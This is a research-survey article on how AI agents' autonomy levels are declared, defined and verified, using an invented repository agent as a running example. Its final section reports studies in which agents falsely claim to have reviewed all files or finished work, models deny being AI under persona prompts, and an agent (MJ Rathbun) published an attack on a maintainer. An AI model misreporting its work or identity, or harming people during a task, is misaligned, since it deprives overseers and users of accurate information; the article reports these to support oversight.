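# Self-Reported and Verified Autonomy Levels for AI Agents

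## What an autonomy level is and who relies on it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps. The tools are software that the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing, approving or correcting it. An autonomy level is a position on a scale that runs from agents that do nothing without an instruction to agents that work unsupervised. Websites, companies and regulators want to know an agent's level before they decide what it may do, but they can usually rely only on a statement of it. The declared level is the one that the agent, its operators or its developers state. A verified level rests on evidence that an outsider can check without trusting whoever declared the level.

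The word "agent" has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition matters for autonomy levels. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. Both definitions include some independence, so a system that checks with a person at every step would barely qualify. This is awkward for anyone assigning levels, who must be able to call a system an agent and still say it has almost no autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem by defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which leaves the degree of independence open.

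### Autonomy, capability and permission

Capability is what an agent can accomplish, whatever supervision it works under. Permission is what someone has allowed it to reach: the tools, access rights and connected systems that the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups under "action space". Both differ from autonomy, but they are easy to confuse with it because a capable agent with broad access often works alone as well. Two small cases adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) show the differences.

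An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums with nobody watching. Its autonomy is high, but about the worst it can do is return a wrong number. An agent that has many tools and asks its user before each step has low autonomy, even though it could do far more good or harm.

Changing one setting can change either agent's autonomy. Requiring approval for every sum would remove nearly all of the calculator agent's autonomy but make hardly anyone safer. Letting the second agent act without asking would increase its autonomy without changing its model, tools, accounts or capability. It could then send, delete and buy things before anyone checked.

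So a level is not a risk score. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with regulated industries, gives the example of an agent that cannot alter any system of record (the authoritative database of, say, accounts or patients). Such an agent can have high autonomy even under strict compliance rules, because there is little that a wrong action can affect. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), most of them at an ExxonMobil engineering company, want to separate what an agent can do from what it may do, just as an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first. In their procedure, a capability assessment sets the maximum autonomy, and a risk review then decides how much to allow within that limit. They describe a data engineering agent of their own that rated high on capability but was deliberately given less autonomy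 than that rating permitted.

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how involved the user is, and their user may be another AI agent. If a second agent approves every step an agent takes, the first agent would count as low in autonomy, even though no person has looked at anything. That may suit an engineer designing a system of many agents, but it gives the wrong answer to a website operator who wants to know whether a person is paying attention. This is why the definition at the start of this section says "a person".

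### Granted and exercised autonomy

Granted autonomy is what an agent's configuration and permissions let it do without a person. Exercised autonomy is how far it acts without a person in a given period of use. Anyone with access to the settings can determine granted autonomy, but exercised autonomy is visible only from how the agent behaves in use.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. The user can switch on automatic approval, and Anthropic found in its usage data that people do so more often as they gain experience. Switching it on raises granted autonomy at once, but exercised autonomy may stay lower because the agent can still stop to ask a question and the user can still interrupt. Exercised autonomy can also exceed granted autonomy. If a user clicks "approve" without reading, the agent in effect works alone, even though the user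 has formally granted it little autonomy. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of approval-based designs.

Both kinds of autonomy depend on the deployment, not just the model. Anthropic's researchers describe autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 products from public information as of the end of 2025, includes two that run on OpenAI's models but differ in autonomy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. HubSpot's Breeze is a tool businesses use to build their own workflow agents, and a Breeze agent can start when a database changes and finish its task without approval. Autonomy also varies within a single product. One chat window may both answer questions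 and act on websites, and users may not anticipate which requests lead to real actions. Even two copies of the same underlying system can differ, because each can have its own tools and prompts, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*.

A statement of an agent's autonomy level therefore needs to specify a deployment and a date. "This model is supervised" is incomplete without them. Feng and colleagues partly account for this in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which a third party states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment may invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer must renew it. But the certificate would stay in force if a user gradually stopped reading what he approves, because none of those things would have changed.

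### The parties and what each can see

Four parties have a stake in the level. The developer builds the agent, and there are often several developers: one company trains the model and another writes the scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies prompts, memory and tools. The operator runs the agent and answers for it. The user gives it instructions; in a hobby project user and operator are usually the same person. The relying party is the website, platform, company or regulator that must decide how to treat an agent it does not run. (Chan and colleagues draw up a similar cast. They write "deployer" for the operator, and the nearest thing to a relying party in their list is the provider of a service that the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site.)

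The operator is best placed to see what the agent does because it runs the system and has access to the inputs and outputs by default, though it may choose not to keep them out of respect for users' privacy. The provider of a service sees only the outputs that reach that service. For example, a booking site that receives an order for a ticket can't tell from the order whether a person compared fares and placed it themselves or the agent placed it while they were asleep.

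Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that developers know how an agent works inside and can read its intermediate reasoning, while people outside the leading companies have little information even about design and safety testing. But developers tend to see only their own component. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably join the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models into whole sessions, and an agent that looks fully independent to Anthropic may have a human reviewer at a later step. Staufer and colleagues found that knowledge is also split on platforms where businesses build agents. The platform's operator cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

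What users can see varies widely by product. Ten of the 30 products in the Index display detailed traces of the agent's actions, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a limit. Relying parties get even less information. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for 21 of the 30 products, and six present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. A website's operator may not know that a visitor is an agent, let alone its autonomy level.

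An operator can also keep developers from seeing everything an agent does. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

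### What a relying party does with a level

A relying party mostly uses an autonomy level to decide what to allow an agent to do. If the level is accurate, the relying party can use it to determine whether a person will review an action before it takes effect. If someone will, wider permissions are easier to justify. Otherwise, the relying party has to review the action itself or limit the agent to actions that it can undo. Zheng and colleagues class a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, unlike commands that run a chemical process. That seems right up to a point, because maintainers can remove a bad change from the code but not from computers that have already installed it.

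Speed is another reason to ask about an agent's autonomy level. Chan and colleagues note that an agent without a person in the loop may take many consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Having a person approve each step slows the agent down, and a site that cannot count on this needs its own rate limit. Wikipedia's bot policy separates bots, which need no further human decisions after launch, from slower tools that assist a human editor. A Bot Approvals Group approves and supervises bot activity.

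When an agent is misbehaving, people need to know whom to contact, and the useful fact about its autonomy is whether anyone is near enough to stop it. Shambaugh had no way to reach MJ Rathbun's operator, so he publicly asked everyone who ran an agent on the same software, OpenClaw, to check whether this one was theirs. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

Responsibility after the event depends partly on the same facts. If a person approved the harmful step, that person is the obvious one to hold responsible; if nobody did, attention turns to whoever started the agent and whoever built it. The level can also determine which rules apply. Matplotlib required contributions to come from people, according to a press summary in the AI Incident Database, and some laws require human oversight for certain uses of AI. Applying a rule like Matplotlib's requires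 only a yes-or-no answer about whether a contribution came from a person, while applying Wikipedia's requires something closer to a level.

Shambaugh says the precise degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but does not change what the episode means for everyone else. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without its operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. He is surely right about the harm already done, since the post was just as damaging on any of the three accounts. But a maintainer's decision on the next request depends on whether a person will read the next change before it goes in.

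### The repository agent

In this invented example, an open-source project keeps its code in a public repository. Outsiders can report faults in entries called issues and propose changes in entries called pull requests. Merging a pull request makes the change part of the project, and only someone with write access can do it. The repository agent starts up every four hours and reads the issues. It writes code, runs it in a container (a sealed-off environment where faulty code can do little damage), and opens pull requests. It now asks for permission to merge them.

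Under the agent's original settings, its operator had to approve each merge. Two weeks after starting the agent, the operator switched on automatic approval, so the approval step still exists but no longer requires a person. The project's maintainers, the relying party, have an access form with three options: "operator-directed", "supervised" and "mostly autonomous". The operator ticked "operator-directed" and never changed it.

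On the day of the switch, the agent's granted autonomy rose but its declared level stayed the same. It is unclear whether its exercised autonomy changed, because the operator may still read every pull request. The tick may be honest if the operator meant only that he chose the project and set the task. It may equally have overstated his role from the first day, since a timer rather than a person starts each run.

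The maintainers can see the pull requests, the comments and when they appear, but not the approval setting. The company whose model writes the code can see requests for code, but not whether anyone reads the result. The operator knows the settings and his own habits, but he is the one asking for merge rights. What evidence would justify the maintainers in believing or rejecting that tick?

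## Choosing a scale whose levels can be checked

The maintainers cannot check the operator's answer until they know what would make it false. Their form offers three options, "operator-directed", "supervised" and "mostly autonomous", but defines none of them. An operator who approves every merge could truthfully tick any of the three, because he chose the project, he checks the results, and the agent does nearly all the work in between.

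Researchers and companies have published at least a dozen scales that the maintainers could use instead. Most have four to six numbered levels, from a person in charge of everything at the bottom to the agent working more or less alone at the top. But the scales measure different things, so an agent can move up on one while staying at the same level on another.

### Where the levels come from

The idea of autonomy levels comes from research on how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in the 1970s for operating undersea machines remotely. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues gave separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In their model, a machine can be highly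 automated in its analysis but barely automated in its actions. The complaint that a single scale mixes separate functions therefore predates today's agents.

The best-known scale is SAE J3016, the driving standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must stay engaged and watch the road. At Level 3 the car drives and a person is the fallback. Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, credits the standard in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* with giving regulators, manufacturers, insurers and buyers a shared vocabulary. He modelled his own six levels for agents on J3016. *Data Agents* (2026) also bases its levels on the standard, using 0 to 5 for agents that manage and analyse data.

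The numbers of the driving levels are easier to copy than the requirements attached to them. A driving level holds only under stated operating conditions, and a highly automated car that can't continue must bring itself to a state of minimal risk. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts both requirements to software, replacing the operating conditions with the range of situations for which a policy is valid, and the safe stop with a rollback to a stable state. An agent can roll back a database change, but not an email it has already sent.

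### What the scales measure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, has the scale that other work on agents adopts most readily. Staufer and colleagues applied it to the products in their Index. The scale measures the role that an agent's design leaves to its user. "Operator" on this scale means a role the user plays, not the party that runs the agent and is accountable for it.

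| Level | User's role | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request, and its suggestions wait for approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its output directly |
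| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles the agent can't clear, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

In this table, a user at L1 approves whatever the agent suggests, and a user at L4 approves the actions that matter. The two levels differ mostly in who plans the work. So an operator who reports approving his agent's actions might have the least autonomous kind of agent on the scale or the second most autonomous.

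*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) measures how much of the work a system can do without oversight from its principal, the person or group who would otherwise direct it. It adapts its levels from the driving standard, and Lassiter and Bent's survey lists them. At level 0, the system depends entirely on the principal. At level 1, it can do a single automated task, and at level 2, it can do several while the principal stays ready to take control. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal for critical decisions. At level 4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at level 5, it can do everything without oversight.

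These levels are intuitive, but "the majority of tasks" requires somebody to count tasks, and the count depends on what qualifies as one task. If the repository agent reads forty issues, writes one fix and waits for its operator to approve the merge, it could be counted as having done 41 of 42 tasks alone, or only the easy part of one task.

"Can do" also describes capability, which the previous section separated from autonomy. Several scales combine the two. According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues (2023) tie higher levels of autonomy to advances in what AI systems can do. In *Data Agents*, a level 4 agent must be reliable as well as unsupervised, and a level 5 agent must invent new methods. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky in which an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that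 paper do not meet this requirement. The requirement is a sensible milestone for a developer, but it ranks agents in the wrong order for a relying party, because an agent that runs unattended and never recognises its limits receives a lower autonomy level than one that hands over when it should.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate capability scale. Their Allowed Autonomy Levels measure how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent. At A1 ("hands on") a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time and corrects its mistakes directly. An A2 agent only advises. An A3 agent acts under human supervision, and each action must be approved, reversible or otherwise limited in the damage it can do. At A4 people set the goals and limits beforehand and no longer watch individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 ("mind off") they set only policies. The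 company's assistant for oilfield engineers is capable enough for A3 but works at A2, because wrongly sized equipment can't be replaced once it is down a well.

Ranking by accountability produces an odd order at the bottom of the scale, where A2 agents, which only make recommendations, sit above A1 agents, which carry out small tasks. Zheng and colleagues rank advice higher because it can degrade a person's decisions without the person noticing. Ranking agents only by what they do by themselves would reverse the two levels.

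The remaining scales measure what an agent may do without approval. At Reavis's Level 0, agents only inform. A person approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3, the agent acts alone inside fixed boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and asks about anything beyond them. At Level 4, people watch for anomalies. At Level 5, the agent sets its own goals; Reavis considers this level unfit for companies today. *AI-GRACE* (2026) has four similar levels: recommend, act with approval, act alone within an approved mandate, and coordinate broader work under general supervision. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes similar steps for a trading agent. In a severe market disruption, the agent's authority might shrink from trading on its own to trading within tighter limits, trading only with a person's approval,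 or only recommending trades.

Even scales this similar number their levels differently. An agent that only makes recommendations is at level 0 on Reavis's scale, level 1 in *AI-GRACE*, and level 2 in both Zheng and colleagues' scale and the AAM/5C model. "Level 2" on an access form is therefore close to meaningless unless the form also names the scale.

### The repository agent on three scales

Suppose the maintainers grant the repository agent the merge rights it has asked for. The operator would have to approve each merge under the agent's original settings, but not with automatic approval switched on. The table shows where both arrangements fall on three of the scales.

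| Scale | Operator approves each merge | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L4, approver | Between L4 and L5 |
| Work done without oversight (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Level 3 | Level 4, or level 5 if nobody oversees it at all |
| Accountability accepted (Zheng and colleagues) | A3 | A3 if someone supervises and merges count as reversible; otherwise A4 |

On the user-role scale, the agent clearly starts at L4, since it plans and writes everything itself and then asks the operator for approval. Once approval is automatic, the operator is no longer an approver in any useful sense. He isn't an observer either, because an L5 user has only logs and an off-switch, and Staufer and colleagues describe that level as having no means for user involvement. This operator can still rewrite the agent's instructions, undo a merge or turn approval back on. It is not unusual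 for an agent to run unattended while its owner remains reachable, but the scale has no level for this arrangement.

When an agent that needed its principal to merge code starts merging without them, it moves up a level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, provided that merging counts as the "critical" decision. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, its level may not change. They allow unapproved actions at A3 if the actions are reversible, and they count commits to a repository as reversible. But a project that automatically publishes each merge to its users can't fully undo it, which would put the agent at A4.

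An accountability scale has a further problem here. Zheng and colleagues wrote theirs for a company that both runs the agent and suffers from its mistakes. The repository agent's operator can accept any level of accountability, but a bad merge harms the maintainers and everyone who installs their software.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write, defend and attack software, has a scale that fits better. At its L2, a person approves each action. At L3, the missing level, the system acts alone on reversible actions with limited consequences, while a person can veto or halt it in real time and checks a sample afterwards. Whether the agent qualifies for L3 depends on facts about the operator that can't be read from any setting. For example, the agent starts up every four hours, including at night, so someone would have to be awake then to veto its actions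 in real time.

So the claim "this is a level 3 agent" is true only before the switch on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, it may be true both before and after. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, it is true only after the switch, if at all. Naming the scale would remove some of the confusion, but the definitions would still depend on things the maintainers can't see.

### Four tests for a checkable level

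Reavis leaves open how anyone could verify that a system operates at its claimed level, and what evidence would show it. The answer depends largely on how the level is worded. The problem with the repository agent suggests that a level's definition should state an observable event, a period, a class of action, and who must be able to see the evidence.

A level can be checked if it depends on an observable event, such as a merge or an approval. Some published levels instead describe a person's state of mind, which nobody can look up. A principal must "remain engaged" at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 2, and a supervisor is "mind on" at Zheng and colleagues' A4. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, has a better basis for its five levels, which is the strongest behaviour that a system performs without a new human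 decision. It also grades the behaviour that evaluators saw, not what the design might permit.

The word "new" matters because the operator made only one decision, when he switched on automatic approval, and every later merge relies on it. Also, if he approves a change and the agent then revises it, nobody has approved the version that goes into the project. A careful definition would count only approvals of the final version.

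When levels are defined by events, a low level is much harder for an operator to prove than a high one. One merge without approval is enough to show that an agent acts alone, but showing that it never does requires a complete record of its merges and a matching approval for each. The AAM/5C model addresses this by making the record part of the level's definition. Its Level 2 covers only systems that recommend actions from a fixed list, leave the decision to a person, and log every recommendation. An auditor can then compare the recommendations with what was done.

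A level should state the period it covers. The repository agent's operator was telling the truth about merges for two weeks, but without dates, an operator can keep calling a level true because it once was. The period also needs some activity in it. If an agent merged nothing in September, the claim that it merged nothing without approval that month is correct but worthless. The number of actions should therefore appear beside the dates.

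An autonomy level should specify which class of action it covers, because an agent may have different amounts of freedom to read, write, test, merge and publish. If the form doesn't specify the class, an operator can truthfully report of the same agent either that it does nearly everything alone or that a person approves everything important. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of the software lifecycle. *AI-GRACE* requires approval at its second level only for "consequential external" actions, so an agent can look something up or prepare a draft without asking.

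That is the right idea, but people can disagree about which actions are "consequential", and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that deciding this may be hard. A form for one project can avoid the disagreement by naming an action that either happened or didn't, such as the agent merging into the main branch.

**Who can see the evidence.** Zheng and colleagues want levels to rest on externally observable behaviour, so that different reviewers reach the same conclusion. However, their reviewers work for the company that runs the agent and can presumably ask to see its settings, which the maintainers can't do. A perfect log on the operator's computer would satisfy the other three tests, but the maintainers would still have only his word for it. The same level can be verified for the company that deploys an agent but only declared for a website that the agent visits, so the definition has to name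 who can inspect the record.

With these tests in hand, the maintainers could replace "mostly autonomous" on their form. The agent has no merge rights yet, so the statement has to concern the pull requests it has been opening:

> In the 30 days before this request, the agent opened ___ pull requests in this repository. It opened ___ of them without a person first approving the final version. For each pull request, the maintainers can see who approved the final version and when, or that nobody did.

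The statement gives two numbers instead of "mostly", so the maintainers can decide for themselves what proportion worries them. If they later grant merge rights, they can change "opened" to "merged". An operator who approves changes in a private window would have to start recording his approvals on the project's site, from his own account. This is a nuisance, but not an unreasonable condition for write access to other people's code.

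The new wording makes approval visible, but no definition can exclude rubber-stamping. Even a script that clicks for the operator would produce the same entries as careful reading. Still, the maintainers now have a statement that could turn out to be false when checked, which was never possible with "mostly autonomous".

### One number or a profile

Giving each class of action its own level already departs from the single ladder, and some researchers would go much further. *INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, makes the fullest case against ladders. Its basic objection is that each level combines several characteristics, so a system with an unusual combination fits no level. Carmakers use "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because it is unclear where Level 3 begins. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car has a person in fallback control, but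 a Level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not. During the debates on what became Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, the responsible minister told Parliament that the SAE levels were not precise enough for technical standards.

Porter and colleagues also worry that people will assume a low level means low risk, even when a fast-changing environment makes the system hard to keep safe.

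Porter and colleagues propose instead a profile with eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5 and plotted on a radar chart. Six dimensions cover how loosely people have specified the system, how well it adapts, how many kinds of task it does, how complex those tasks are, and how varied and changeable its surroundings are. The other two divide autonomy itself into independence from intervention, where a person steps in to make the system work, and independence from oversight, where a person watches or checks it. Porter and colleagues criticize Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-part profile for treating these two as one.

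The repository agent shows why the split is useful. Automatic approval makes it more independent of intervention, and anyone who can read the settings can confirm that. Its independence from oversight might be 3 if the operator checks the results after every run, 4 if he audits them at regular intervals, or 5 if he looks only when somebody complains. The maintainers don't know which of these he does, so in a profile they can leave that entry blank. If they had to give a single level, they would have to guess, and readers couldn't tell that the level was based on a guess.

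Shajari's paper states the objection more formally. A ⪯ B means that authority A is no more permissive than authority B in any respect, so B allows every request that A allows. This relation is a partial order, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one setting might let the repository agent merge any number of documentation changes without approval, while another lets it merge one code change a day. Each allows something that the other forbids, so neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A holds. A single ladder must still put one setting above the other or both on the same rung, and any of these placements will reflect somebody's opinion about documentation and code.

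Ladders remain in use because people have to act on them. Reavis wants stricter controls at higher levels. A business owner could approve a Level 1 system and review it once a year, while a Level 4 system would need an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. He estimates, from conversations with practitioners and from industry surveys, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification at all, and for them a rough ladder would be an improvement. Zheng and colleagues say they settled on five levels because lawyers and risk managers have to apply them alongside engineers, and people will misapply or ignore a framework they find too complicated. Porter and colleagues themselves grant that ladders have helped people compare systems and plan their development.

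This is a good argument for having few levels but a weaker one for giving each agent only one level, as Reavis partly concedes. He notes that Level 3 autonomy over easily reversed actions carries a very different risk from the same level over financial transactions, and suggests a matrix of levels and action types. Controls can scale with a level once everyone knows which actions it covers.

Full profiles also have drawbacks. Eight dimensions with six levels each allow 6⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 million, too many to write an access rule for each. Sixteen people tried out the INSYTE framework in two rounds. Four of the seven participants in the first round found the process no worse than "some effort", as did all nine in the second, after revisions. These results are encouraging about usability, but the participants were professionals who build, study or assess AI systems, and the study's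 stated aims did not include testing whether two assessors would give the same system the same scores. That consistency matters more to a relying party than usability, because eight scores that depend on the assessor are no easier to check than one.

A compromise is to collect several attributes and let some of them cap the level. *ARC* (2026), a compliance scheme for robots, has autonomy levels from A0 to A5, but it caps a robot at A2 if it gives people physical assistance, or if it learns from a whole fleet's experience, unless each site controls the updates from that learning. A robot that fails the conditions of its permission automatically drops a level. A site manager still gets a single number to use, and anyone who disputes it can see which attribute capped it. Staufer and colleagues take a looser approach in their Index, which lists the autonomy level beside separate entries for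 approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops.

A small table would be enough for the maintainers, with a row for each action they care about, such as opening a pull request, merging it or publishing a release. The columns would record whether a person approves the final version beforehand, whether anyone checks it afterwards and how soon, and who can stop the agent. The maintainers can then decide on each action separately, for example by letting the agent merge documentation while a maintainer still handles releases. Some entries will rest only on the operator's word, and the maintainers can mark those as declared and the rest as verified, which a single tick would not allow.

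## What a model can know and say about its own autonomy

The maintainers could also ask the agent whether a person approves its changes. It reads the project's issues every four hours, so if they opened an issue with the question, they would probably get a reply the same day. Only the agent took part in every step of its work. But a language model writes the reply, which can be only as reliable as the information the model receives.

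### Which facts reach the model

A model answers from its context, the text that the scaffolding sends it for each reply. The context usually contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), recent messages, and the results of the agent's tool calls. For everything else, the model has only its training, which normally ended before the operator set up the agent.

| Fact that bears on autonomy | Does it appear in the context? |
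|---|---|
| The approval setting | Only if the operator describes it in the prompt or the agent can open its own configuration file |
| Whether a person read a change before approving it | No. A careful reading, a careless click and an automatic rule can all return the same "approved" |
| Who wrote the latest instruction | The instruction appears, but its author may not. A timer or another agent can send text in the place where a user's message normally goes |
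| Whether anyone reads the logs afterwards | No, unless a reader writes back |
| What happens to the agent's output | Only if the agent looks later, for example by reopening its pull request |

Suppose the operator wrote "I approve every change" in the system prompt and left it there after switching on automatic approval. The model still receives an approval for each change, so it would honestly report that a person approves every one. The report would be wrong if the operator has stopped reading the changes. Without that sentence in the prompt, the model might make the opposite mistake. It would see a timer start each run and no sign of a person, and might report that it works unsupervised even though the operator reads every pull request.

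The context may contain clues about who approves the model's actions. An approval that arrives at three in the morning, one second after the request, probably came from a rule. A capable model might notice this and doubt what the prompt says, but anyone with the same log could make the same inference without asking the model.

A model can misreport its autonomy for reasons other than missing facts. The operator's prompt may supply a false answer, or the model may repeat a stock answer it learned in training. It may also misstate its autonomy strategically, even though its context contains the truth.

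### Whether introspection could fill the gap

Researchers use "introspection" to mean a model's ability to report on its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. A model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate, but it fails the causal condition if the model merely learned the sentence in training.

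Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by recording the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that activity to a model's processing and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the layer and strength that worked best.

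*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that doesn't require interpreting free-form replies. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked three open-weight models to name the position or answer "none". The models' average accuracy on the injected trials ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The test used concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, which raises these figures. False alarm rates also varied widely. When nothing had been injected and the positions were labelled with shuffled digits, one model correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

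Researchers disagree about whether such results show that a model monitors itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the model's internal activity alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with something. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these prompts as injections. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, they could not reliably tell these prompts from injections. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain both results. Singh and colleagues conclude that the tests fail to establish introspection, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

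*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case where self-report failed almost completely. The researchers induced a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour. They could still detect the state in the model's processing as it formed its answer. Yet when questioned, the model reported the state hardly more often than in control trials, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points.

Even a model with perfect introspection could not tell maintainers whether the operator reads a pull request, unless some evidence of this reached its context. Introspection could help only with the model's own contribution to exercised autonomy, such as how readily it stops to ask.

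The evidence for self-report is more encouraging on habits of this kind. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes two of the most favourable results. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then state "The code I write is insecure", though the training data never described the code that way. A model that can do this might also be able to report that it rarely asks permission.

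But *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of self-knowledge unreliable when nobody has trained the model to report it, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds it domain-specific. So a model that describes its coding habits correctly may still be wrong about its habit of asking permission. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that when agents made decisions with a partner, their statements about who was responsible had little connection with how far they had compromised. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, as noted earlier, also fell short of recognising when to hand over to a person. An agent's promise to ask when it is unsure is therefore weak evidence that it will, until someone has seen it do so.

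### Answers that come from the prompt

Operators can write almost anything in a system prompt, and models often go along with it. The best evidence concerns whether the speaker is an AI, which is a simpler question than autonomy.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers when the prompt was empty or described an AI assistant, but in only 36.2% when it assigned a human profession. Some models playing a neurosurgeon claimed to have gone through medical school and surgical residencies. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.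 The models could identify themselves as AI, but whether they did depended largely on the prompt.

Diep never asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models with direct questions that ordinary people had typed or spoken. The system prompts assigned roles such as a bank's customer service agent but gave no instruction about disclosure. The share of replies that clearly disclosed ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models and from 10% to 57% among six speech models (evasive replies counted as failures). Adding one instruction to suppress disclosure brought even the best models below 30%. In text, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation, more than the choice of model (18%).

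A prompt should sway an answer about autonomy even more easily. These models had learned in training that they were AI systems, so a persona had to override what they had learned. But no model learns in training whether this particular operator reads his pull requests. If the prompt describes the repository agent as supervised, the model may have no information that contradicts it.

### Reports that contradict the agent's own record

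Agents also make false statements about facts in their context. The clearest evidence comes from reports of finished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. Each job's files together fitted within every model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

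Even under this lenient rule, the agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, and another 27.5% with a report that didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 did best on this measure, with a misleading report in 59% of its incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file.

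The agent's context included a record of what it had opened, so missing facts don't explain the false claims well. But the agent had to compare that record with the list of files, so some of the claims may be careless mistakes. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work.

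In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from a random sample of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. In a separate case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.

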